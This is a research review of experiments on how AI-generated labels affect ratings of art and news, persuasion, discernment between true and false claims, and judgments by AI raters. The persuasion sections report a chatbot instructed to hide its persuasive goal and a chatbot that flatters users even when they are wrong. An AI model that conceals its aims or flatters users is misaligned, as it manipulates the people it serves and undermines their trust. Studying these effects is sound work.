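There is more evidence of a penalty for pictures. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper mainly about book reviews, describes an experiment in which 565 people rated the same paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were presented as AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* cites several more experiments on paintings with the same result, and one on music. Haverals and Martin's readers, who chose between passages by Queneau and GPT-4, also tended to prefer whichever passage was labelled as human-written.

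*Beauty Is Human* also shows how often an accurate label would contradict what people believe about their favourite art. It uses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was human-made, then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. Labels might therefore lower ratings of the best-loved AI pictures more than ratings of other AI pictures, but this is only a guess, since nobody in the test saw a label.

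In the same paper's poetry data, people rated AI-written poems higher than human-written ones, but they rated poems they believed were human-written higher than poems they believed were AI-written. The second gap was about as large as the effect of telling people who the author was.

Research on advertising has measured what people do as well as what they say. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on a 2026 paper by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, who analysed eight studies that included data from Meta. Disclosing the use of AI lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. That would be about a fifth of all clicks if 10% of viewers normally clicked, and about three quarters if 3% did. Viewers took the disclosed ads as a sign of low effort and assumed that the product was poor too. The drop was larger for handmade products, where buyers are paying for someone's effort, and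 smaller for ads that stressed the efficiency of machines.

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025), in *Made with AI*, found that engagement on TikTok fell when videos carried AI disclosures. TikTok didn't assign the labels at random, so its data can't fully separate the effect of the label from the kind of video that carries one, but six experiments showed the same drop. Carney and colleagues think the label weakens the parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that viewers feel with a creator, by suggesting that the creator put in less effort. They don't think viewers found the videos worse. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the drop.

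These results seem to conflict with those of Abel and Johnson, whose readers rated a story lower under an AI label but were just as willing to finish it. This may be because a reader halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, while someone who comes across an ad or a short video has no such reason to continue. If so, labels will matter most when people are choosing what to open.

### One average and many cases

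*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect was d = -0.21 (confidence interval -0.29 to -0.14). This is often a useful benchmark, but it covers much more than labels on texts and pictures. It also includes reactions to robots, and to AI compared with a human in medicine, finance, law and transport.

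The average is precise, but it says little about any single case. For that, the right measure is a prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in a new study would probably fall. It has to allow for real differences between cases as well as for uncertainty about the average. In these data the true effects vary from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.50, while the standard error of the average is only about 0.04. The interval is therefore

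-0.21 ± 1.97 × √(0.50² + 0.04²),

or from about -1.20 to 0.78.

Suppose a publisher wants to know how an AI label would affect ratings of its travel guides. At the bottom of the interval, a random rating under the human label would be higher than a random rating under the AI label about 80 times in 100. At the top, the rating under the AI label would be higher about 71 times in 100. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are positive and more than a quarter are below -0.5. So the publisher can't infer much from the average. Studying more people wouldn't help, because the interval's width comes from real differences between cases.

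The label's effect on the travel guides may depend on how much autonomy the AI had and which human it is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of -0.28 where AI had extensive autonomy, but only -0.05, which isn't distinguishable from zero, where its autonomy was limited. This fits the explanation that readers object to full automation. People also preferred human experts to AI (-0.27), but had no preference between AI and human non-experts (0.01). A label that replaces the name of a well-known travel writer should therefore lower ratings more than one on a guide with no particular author.

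Some of the spread comes from studies of things other than labeled writing. Robots drew the worst reactions, with an average of -0.83, and transport was nearly as bad. The interval for AI labels on articles alone is probably narrower, since ratings fell by similar amounts across the news experiments.

The average has also shrunk over time, from -0.42 in 2015–2019 to -0.12 since 2020. For judgments of competence and performance it is now about zero, although emotional reactions are still negative. The research that Zehnle and colleagues pooled ends in 2023, before most people had much experience with chatbots. *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, presents the decline as a continuing move towards acceptance. That may be right, but Wang and colleagues still found a clear accuracy penalty in mid-2024, and accuracy ratings are judgments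 of competence. Zehnle and colleagues also report smaller effects in more realistic studies, except for the 21 effects from field settings, which averaged -0.25.

### Attitudes and attention

The label's effect also depends on readers' attitudes to AI. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, each standard deviation of warmth towards AI raised willingness to recommend the story by 1.17 points under Claude's name and by 0.39 points under the human name. Readers who disliked AI preferred the story under the human name, but readers who liked AI showed no such preference.

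Familiarity with AI might also reduce the penalty. Wang and colleagues told half of their participants, before they read the article, what generative AI is and that news media had begun to use it. They expected this explanation to increase the penalty, but it reduced it. The drop was roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it, for an average of 0.163. They suspect that the explanation made AI seem normal, so the label was no longer a shock. In the fashion-story experiment, however, people who rated their own AI skills highly reacted to the labels much as others did.

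It is less clear whether people who already distrust the news react more strongly to labels. Toff and Simon found the largest drop among people who trusted the news most and among those who knew most about how journalists work. People who didn't trust the news at all showed no drop. In a Trusting News survey of readers of ten newsrooms about labels on real stories, people who distrusted the news were more likely to report that the label had reduced their trust. Both findings may be correct, because someone who already gives an outlet a very low score has little room to lower it but can still report that a label reduced their trust.

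Such statements are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the same survey, 42% of readers said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. The respondents had chosen to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and the survey had no unlabeled comparison group. In Altay and Gilardi's 2023 experiment, 62.3% of participants expected labels to lower their own accuracy ratings, but the actual drop was about a fifth of a point.

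Many people also miss the label. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people read short texts about nutrition and rated how trustworthy, interesting and understandable the texts were, and whether they would act on the information or share it. Telling people that AI had written the text made no difference to any rating, but only 41.5% of the AI group noticed the source.

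If a label affects only the 41.5% of people who notice it, a penalty of d = -0.25 among them averages out to about -0.10 across the whole group. An experiment would need about 1,500 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, far more than this one had. Its result is good evidence that an easily missed source line has little effect on the average reader, but weak evidence about readers who know that AI wrote the text. Li, Yang and Yu also found no significant overall effect of AI labels on credibility, with only 236 people.

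Researchers can't fix this by comparing people who noticed the label with those who didn't. In the nutrition experiment, the people who noticed it tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so their ratings might have differed anyway. Excluding inattentive people can also unbalance the groups, as happened when Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe the label. Todasco and Cesare removed 43 of their 300 participants for misremembering the author, including 27% of those who read one particular story under the human label but only 12% of the others.

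How many people notice a label depends heavily on its design. More than 80% of participants noticed the disclosures that Trusting News placed at the bottom of an article or in a sidebar. Only 44% noticed those that appeared when the reader hovered over an icon, and only 26% did for translated stories. Longer labels were also easier to spot. Timing matters too. Kerim and colleagues found that a label shown before an ad harmed people's attitudes more, and that labels drew attention early and away from the advertiser's message.

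Trusting News suggests that a label readers have to click on could be a good compromise. It would reduce the trust penalty, but mostly because fewer people would learn that the newsroom had used AI. A newsroom that chose the labels that reduced trust least would end up with the ones that inform the fewest readers.

### Evidence that would settle the size

A more useful experiment would show people the same works, randomly labeled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted", with a human name or with no author. With about 3,000 people per label, it could measure the average difference between two labels to within 0.05 standard deviations, whereas another small experiment with two stories would add little.

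It would also need many works, because results from two summer stories can't be generalized to all fiction, however many people read them. If the label effect varied between works as much as it does between the cases that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, an average over 25 works would be uncertain by about 0.2 standard deviations either way, and an average over 100 works by about 0.1. The effect probably varies much less between articles in one newspaper, but researchers will have to measure that. The works should include poor ones, good ones, and some that people already love.

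To find out how many readers notice the label, the researchers could ask a separate group. This would avoid alerting the raters or having to exclude any of them. The researchers should also state in advance how small an effect they would treat as no effect, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their chatbot banners.

Platforms could measure behaviour better than surveys can. TikTok or Meta could show a label to a random half of viewers and compare how many in each half click, watch to the end or come back. Where the law requires a visible label, they could still randomly vary its wording and position.

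Such an experiment could also test the two main explanations against each other. If readers mainly fear that nobody checked the text, labeling it as reviewed by an editor should remove most of the penalty, even if writing it took seconds. If they mainly care about effort, that label should reduce the penalty less than evidence that someone spent a week on the piece.

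## Do labels make messages less persuasive?

Simply labeling a message as AI-written seems to make little difference to how much it changes people's opinions. But most of the evidence comes from well-sourced arguments that people saw only once. Persuasion falls more when people learn other relevant information, such as that a chatbot has been instructed to change their mind.

### Written arguments

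In July 2024 Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words arguing that geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay their athletes, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. They picked topics on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages could change people's minds and the study could detect whether a label weakened that effect. GPT-4o wrote every message, with instructions to include two expert sources and a quotation, and the researchers corrected its factual errors.

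One group read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third got no information about the author. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Support for the policy rose by 9.44 points on a 100-point scale with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label.

For labelling laws, the most relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label, because those laws leave human writing unlabelled. After adjustment for the topic and people's earlier views, the AI label changed the shift in people's views by 0.11 points (95% interval -1.73 to 1.96). The label therefore probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of a message's effect, but it could have removed a tenth.

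The label didn't significantly change ratings of the message either. Compared with no label, perceived accuracy fell by 0.35 points out of 100 (-2.67 to 1.96) and willingness to share by 1.65 (-5.49 to 2.19). Wang and colleagues found an accuracy penalty of about 4% of the scale, which is outside the interval for accuracy here. The word "expert" may explain the difference, because it credits the AI with a competence that a legally required label wouldn't mention. It probably doesn't explain the persuasion result, since Wang and colleagues attributed their article simply to ChatGPT and support for the policy still didn't change.

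Older people may react more strongly to the labels. Among participants above the median age, messages moved opinion 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label (interval -5.80 to -0.46). The AI label's disadvantage compared with no label was 1.36 points and not significant, so part of the gap may come from older readers being more persuaded by messages labeled as a human expert's. Gallegos and colleagues found that Republicans moved 4.70 points more under the AI label than with no label, but this wasn't significant after correcting for the number of groups compared. Opposite reactions in different groups may cancel out in the average, but this experiment was too small to show it.

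Research on health messages has mostly measured steps toward persuasion, such as credibility and recall. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) showed 1,500 Americans four real Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A false notice that AI had generated or edited the posts lowered their credibility by 0.18 on a seven-point scale and the odds of answering questions about them correctly by 17%. The paper reports this as 17% less information retained. That overstates the drop, because people got about 79% of the answers right on average, and a 17% cut in the odds lowers that to about 76%.

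Each post also linked to further information, and the notice did not significantly change how often people clicked the link. But people clicked fewer than one link in ten, and the estimate is so imprecise that the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of a click.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 614 young Australians each rate 50 anti-vaping ads. Labels crediting AI, the World Health Organization or both made no significant overall difference to how convincing or discouraging people found the ads. The researchers did not measure participants' views on vaping before and after they saw the ads.

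### Conversations

Chatbots can answer objections, so they have more chances to persuade than a fixed text does. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot's instructions were always to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Some people saw no label. Others saw the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat and a banner throughout it.

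Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. The adjusted difference was 0.06 points (90% interval -1.97 to 2.08), well within the 3.7 points that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance was negligible. Inattention can't explain this, because almost 98% of the labelled group remembered the label. In the nutrition study, only 41.5% noticed the source line.

However, the label gave people almost no new information, because 98% or 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even falsely remembered seeing a label. So the experiment is strong evidence about chatbots that people already recognise as AI but, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge, much weaker evidence about posts in a feed when readers can't guess who or what wrote them.

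In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on people believing it is an AI. They had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. They told half of them that they were talking to an AI and the others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected an AI, but leaving those people out didn't change the result.

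*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and did find a difference. Of 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, about two thirds debated a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group talked with it about an unrelated topic. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when people thought they were debating an AI and by 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would make the messages more persuasive, because people would find a machine more neutral and less threatening.

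The gap of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2) is the clearest sign that an AI label can weaken an argument, but it's probably too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group. Including those 87 would shrink the gap to about 4 points if they had changed their minds only as much as people in the AI group, and to about 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all. Nobody debated a conspiracy theory without a label, so some of the gap may exist because seeming human made the arguments more persuasive. Health may still be a special case, because people have more at stake in it than in an old assassination.

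### Warnings about purpose and bias

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same badge along with a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The notice named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. These participants also argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

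The experiment doesn't show which part of the notice mattered. It had no human canvasser for comparison, and many people would be wary of a human too if they learned that the person had orders to conceal their purpose. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices.

Suspicion of political bias has a similar but smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the view that most economists hold. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement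 fell by 0.86, which is 28% less (interval 16% to 40%). The warned group wrote more and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. Everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so the loss of persuasion came from the alleged bias, not from learning that the source was AI.

Warnings about flattery had less effect. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a chatbot took people's side in a personal conflict. The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in its morals (d = -0.18), trust in its performance (-0.11) and willingness to use it again (-0.15). A third banner, which added that such flattery harms relationships and well-being, had similar effects. Neither warning reliably made people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

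Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence supports this well for willingness to repair the conflict under the strongest banner, where the effect was -0.01 and the interval excludes any benefit above 0.09. The evidence is weaker for people's belief that they were in the right, which the two warnings lowered by 0.08 and 0.09, almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. The drop in trust is statistically significant and the drop in belief isn't, but the effects are too close together to show that the warnings reduced trust without reducing influence.

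They suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't change, since people felt just as understood and validated with the warnings as without them. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but assume that they themselves deserve its praise.

### How trust can fall while influence doesn't

An argument can give readers reasons that don't depend on who wrote it. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the message about college athletes cited the revenue of college sports, a university study of what players are worth, and a former basketball player who favoured paying them. Someone who distrusts AI can still trust those sources. Boissin and colleagues attribute the chatbot's success to the facts it gathered, and expect that a human who could gather the same facts would do as well.

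The source of a message matters more when readers have to rely on it for the facts. A realistic picture of an event is an extreme case, because it counts as evidence only if the event took place. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments on social media posts with AI-generated images, in which labels lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels made the posts less persuasive, which is reasonable if the image was the main reason to believe the claim.

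Researchers also ask different questions. A label can easily affect answers to "Is this article accurate?" because that question prompts readers to consider where the article came from. When they are asked "Do you support a basic income?", the label's effect can get lost among their thoughts about money, work and fairness.

Some of the gap may be simple arithmetic. Suppose that a label lowers a message's perceived accuracy from 64 to 60 out of 100, roughly the size of the drop that Wang and colleagues found. If people moved in proportion to how accurate they thought the message was, a shift of 9.4 points would become

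9.4 × 60 / 64 = 8.8 points.

Trust would affect persuasion in this example, but the loss in persuasion would be only 0.6 points. If opinions varied as much as they did in Gallegos and colleagues' data, an experiment would need about 10,000 people per label to detect that loss 80% of the time, and theirs had about 530. So experiments of the usual size could keep finding lower trust but no difference in opinions, even if lower trust did reduce persuasion.

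### Weak arguments, repetition and delay

If strong evidence protects a message from the effect of its label, labels should hurt weak or false arguments more, and some ratings hint at this. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though the effect was smaller when the arguments were strong. In *Label Over Logic?*, where every comment contained a fallacy, trust was 0.76 higher under the human label than under the AI label, and regular use of AI didn't protect people from this bias. Neither result shows how much the label changed people's opinions on the issues.

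The most useful next experiment would measure opinions before and after people read a message, and would vary both the label and the quality of the argument. Some messages would cite good sources, some would make unsupported claims, and some would be false. Each would appear with no label, with a plain AI label, or with a label that also disclosed who wanted to persuade the reader and of what. The results would show whether the plain label weakens only the bad arguments, as its supporters hope, or weakens all of them equally. Detecting a loss of one point would take about 3,700 people in each group.

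Some participants should see labelled messages every day for several weeks, because a single exposure can't show whether people learn to use a label or stop noticing it. The researchers should also ask everyone again a month later. People often forget where they read a claim before they forget the claim, so a label's effect may not last. The delay raises an ethical problem, since participants would go a month before anyone corrected the false arguments they had read. Invented claims about a fictional town's parking policy would do less harm than false claims about vaccines, but people may not care enough about parking for the result to apply to vaccines.

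## Do labels help people tell true from false?

So far, AI labels haven't reliably helped people tell true claims from false ones. In experiments that tested both, labels usually lowered belief in true claims about as much as in false ones, and sometimes more. Labels do help when nearly all the AI-generated claims are false, because people can then tell that a labeled claim is probably false.

### Origin and truth

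Whether something is AI-generated is separate from whether it is true, and all four combinations appear on social media. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) used posts of each kind. One real photograph accompanied a true report of an attempt to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington, and another accompanied a false claim about an unknown species in Chernobyl. AI-generated images illustrated a false story about a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham and a true one about Lady Gaga appearing in the series *Wednesday*.

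An AI label indicates only an item's origin. To test whether it also helps people judge truth, researchers measure discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. Suppose AI wrote a set of posts, some true and some false, and readers rate how much they believe each one from 0 to 100.

| | Belief in true posts | Belief in false posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60 | 40 | 20 |
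| Label lowers both equally | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Label mostly lowers belief in false posts | 58 | 30 | 28 |
| Label mostly lowers belief in true posts | 50 | 38 | 12 |

Supporters of labels hope for a result like the discernment of 28. But researchers who tested only false posts would find that all three labels lowered belief, and could report success even if discernment had dropped to 12.

An equal drop in belief in true and false claims is also harmful, because readers lose some correct beliefs. Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. A label that makes people doubt everything a little more therefore adds to the more common mistake, doubting true news.

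### Labels on text

In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments, the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the same pattern in two studies of deepfake videos, where warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos. They also describe an experiment by Li and Yang with accurate and inaccurate articles, in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

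An experiment in China had a much worse result. In spring 2024, researchers took articles debunking popular rumours from an official Chinese website and had GPT-4 turn them into short posts in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. They used eight posts about food safety and the prevention of heart and eye disease, four that gave the correct science and four that repeated a rumour. Each of 433 people rated the credibility of all eight on a five-point scale. Each post appeared at random with or without a red warning at the top that AI had generated the text.

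The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.30). It also reduced the advantage of accurate posts over false ones by 0.92 points, so it raised the credibility of false posts by 0.71 points. People rated accurate posts 0.84 points above false ones without the notice and 0.09 points below them with it, though the 0.09-point difference isn't significant.

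The researchers had predicted that the notice would help accurate posts and hurt false ones. They suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts an accurate post that has to explain something. This explanation requires two opposite reactions to the same notice, and the experiment measured neither. People rated true and false labelled posts nearly the same, so a simpler explanation may be that they judged these posts by their source and paid less attention to the content, though this is also a guess.

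Hostility to AI changed the size of these effects. For false posts about food safety, the notice raised credibility by 1.42 points among people one standard deviation below average in hostility, and by 0.69 among people one standard deviation above. It lowered the credibility of accurate food posts by 0.19 points among the less hostile and 0.44 among the more hostile. Discernment about food safety therefore fell by about 1.6 points among the less hostile and 1.1 among the more hostile. For the disease posts, hostility made no significant difference to the effect on false claims. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate disease posts by 0.22 points among the more hostile, but had no significant effect among the less hostile. How much people cared about the topic had no consistent influence.

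A rise of 0.71 is about 18% of the scale, whereas most label effects in the news experiments were between 2% and 4%. However, the rise is based on only four false posts. The notice raised the credibility of the false food posts by 1.05 on average, so the rise for the disease posts must have been only about 0.4, and other rumours might have shown a smaller rise or none. The researchers had chosen false posts that a test group found unconvincing, with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, so the ratings had much more room to rise than to fall. The participants were mostly young, and 85% had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers think optimism about AI in China may explain why their result differs from Western ones, but testing this would require showing the same posts to readers in several countries.

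### Labels on pictures

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed each of 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 posts, six for each combination of real or AI picture and true or false claim. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim in each post, such as whether a mob had stormed a hospital. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so some AI pictures had no label and some real photographs had one.

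Labels might have improved people's judgments by making them think harder about whether claims were true, either for every post or only for the labelled ones. People might instead have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true, without thinking any harder.

The results mostly fit this kind of shortcut. The table shows roughly how likely a typical participant was to believe a typical post of each kind. The percentages are calculated from the odds ratios that Höltervennhoff and colleagues report, and could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

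| | No labels | Correct labels | Some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, AI picture | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, AI picture | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, real photograph | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| False claim, real photograph | 28% | 32% | 31% |

Taken together, the two groups with labels believed fewer false claims with AI pictures than the group without labels, as lawmakers would hope. But they also believed fewer true claims with AI pictures and more false claims with real photographs. All three differences were statistically significant. Labels made no significant difference to belief in true claims with real photographs.

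Höltervennhoff and colleagues measure discernment with a statistic called d′, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to believe or doubt:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) - z(share of false claims believed).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person as inclined to doubt as the average participant, the gap between the shares of true and false claims they believe falls from about 17 percentage points to 15. The drop is small and barely significant (p = 0.046), so there is better evidence that labels failed to help than that they did harm.

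The result also depends on the mix of posts. In the experiment, exactly half of the AI pictures went with false claims. In the table, correct labels on AI pictures reduced belief in false claims by four to five points and belief in true claims by about eight. If believing a false claim is as bad as doubting a true one, these labels prevent more mistakes than they cause only when false claims with AI pictures outnumber true ones by nearly two to one. That may well be the case in news now, because few news agencies illustrate real stories with realistic AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true claims with AI pictures on fact-checking sites, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. But the extra belief in false claims with real photographs would still be a problem, since people also spread misinformation by cropping photographs or taking them out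 of context.

People didn't seem to notice when labels were wrong. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had seen unlabeled AI pictures, compared with 72% of the group that really had. Even so, about three quarters of those who saw labels would like them on real platforms.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar problem for true claims. In two experiments, a total of 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

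### Content without a label

In earlier work on fact-checking, Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the headlines without one slightly more, which is called the implied truth effect. Readers may assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check, when often nobody has checked it. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that in the first of these experiments, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the others by 0.011, about a third as much. Both effects were larger in a second experiment with bigger warnings. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

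The implied authenticity effect occurs when labelling some pictures as AI-generated makes people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany, who each saw six posts with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and six with real news photographs. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. Everyone rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place. An "AI-generated" label lowered this rating by 0.27 standard deviations, and seeing labels raised the rating of unlabelled pictures by 0.057 (interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth as much.

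In this experiment the increase was probably a benefit. Ratings of the real photographs rose by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a move in the right direction. Ratings of the unlabelled AI pictures rose by only 0.011, which isn't significant, though the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differ. Since labels lowered the ratings of labelled AI pictures by about 0.092 and covered half of them, the average change for AI pictures was

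(-0.092 + 0.011) / 2 = -0.04.

The gap between real and invented events therefore widened by about 0.06, so the labels improved discernment. But the test favoured labels, because the AI pictures came from a news agency's fact-checks and the photographs from news outlets, which made AI origin an almost perfect guide to whether an event had happened. The test included no real photographs with false captions, the kind of post that gained from labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. A reader who sees no label may correctly decide that a photograph is real and still be wrong to believe its caption.

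Labelling some content doesn't always make unlabelled content more credible. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to misinformation in text and in pictures. For pictures, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Partial labelling is currently normal. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard machine-readable marks. The harm from partial labelling depends partly on how much AI content goes unlabelled.

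People can also judge a labelled item more harshly when they compare it with other items. In an Airbnb experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that the AI label hurt profiles only when the set seemed to mix AI-written and human-written ones, a pattern they named the Replicant Effect. When every profile had the same label, readers couldn't use it to choose between them. Readers can also compare an item with what they have seen elsewhere, which may be why Wang and colleagues found a penalty even though each person saw only one article.

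These results suggest that readers use AI labels to judge how trustworthy content is. They trust labelled content less and may trust unlabelled content somewhat more. This helps them tell true from false only to the extent that AI-generated content is more likely to be false.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

An alternative is to label content as false or misleading, whether or not AI made it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* compared the two approaches by showing 7,579 Americans one post each, always with a misleading AI-generated picture. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Only the effect of "Manipulated" was significantly larger than that of the AI label. The AI label had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share the post (-0.04, interval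 -0.15 to 0.08), but labels that didn't mention AI reduced it.

In the second experiment, a label that both described a picture as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest drop in either experiment. There was no sign that either message strengthened the other's effect.

Because every post was misleading, these experiments can't show whether any of the labels helped people tell true posts from false ones. But participants did draw conclusions about truth from a label about origin. On average, they said the "AI-Generated" label at least somewhat helped them understand whether the content was true, although the label only described how the picture was made.

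Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between the effects of an "AI-generated" label, which lowered ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label, which lowered them by 0.28. But the "Misleading" label also came with a statement that the post contained AI-generated media, so this was a weak test of whether warnings about harm work better than AI labels.

The main advantage of a harm label may be that it goes only on content judged false or misleading. Altay and Gilardi's "false" label, which had about three times the effect of their AI label, appeared only on false headlines. Harm labels can still have side effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Hoes and colleagues in which three ways of fighting misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information. A watermark can't check claims, so someone has to check each one before it is labeled.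 False posts that nobody has checked may then seem more believable because they have no label, which is known as the implied truth effect.

More detailed disclosure might help people judge whether a post is true separately from how it was made. LeeYouk tested a feed in which creators could explain how and why they had used AI and mark the parts of a picture that it had changed. The 15 viewers used this information to judge posts, but when they thought well of a disclosure, they didn't consistently trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, since an honest creator can still be wrong about the facts, but 15 people are too few to show that viewers in general would do the same.

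*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tests an indicator of "provenance density", meant to give readers more information than a plain AI label. Without any label, participants rated fabricated text slightly but not significantly above true text (6.28 against 5.78, d = -0.21, p = 0.43), perhaps because they took professional-sounding prose for accuracy. With the indicator, they rated true text far above fabricated text (d = 1.82), and it improved discernment significantly more than a plain AI label did. An effect that large needs repeating with more people, because the statistics for the group without labels suggest it had at most a few dozen members. Misconceptions with a high provenance density can also get past the indicator.

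## Do AI raters respond to labels as people do?

Like people, AI raters usually favour work labelled as human-made, but the size of the effect depends on the task. Labels affect models more than people when they choose between two pieces of creative writing, but have almost no effect when models rate how logical an argument is. Models' judgments also change when a label names a particular AI, and models often prefer AI-written text when nothing is labelled.

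Developers use AI raters because they are quick and cheap. Models now score other models' answers, rank creative writing, grade student essays, screen job applications and review code. Leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check manuscripts in 2026 (Popov, 2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*). A model receives the work and everything attached to it, such as an author's name or a filename, as one input. Most readers in the nutrition experiment missed the line naming the source, but a model processes every word of its input.

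### Choosing between two texts

Haverals and Martin gave 13 AI models the same choice between Queneau's and GPT-4's passages as their human participants. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote versions in all 30 styles, and each then judged every model's versions, including its own, against Queneau's. The table shows how often the raters chose the AI version.

| Raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
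|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
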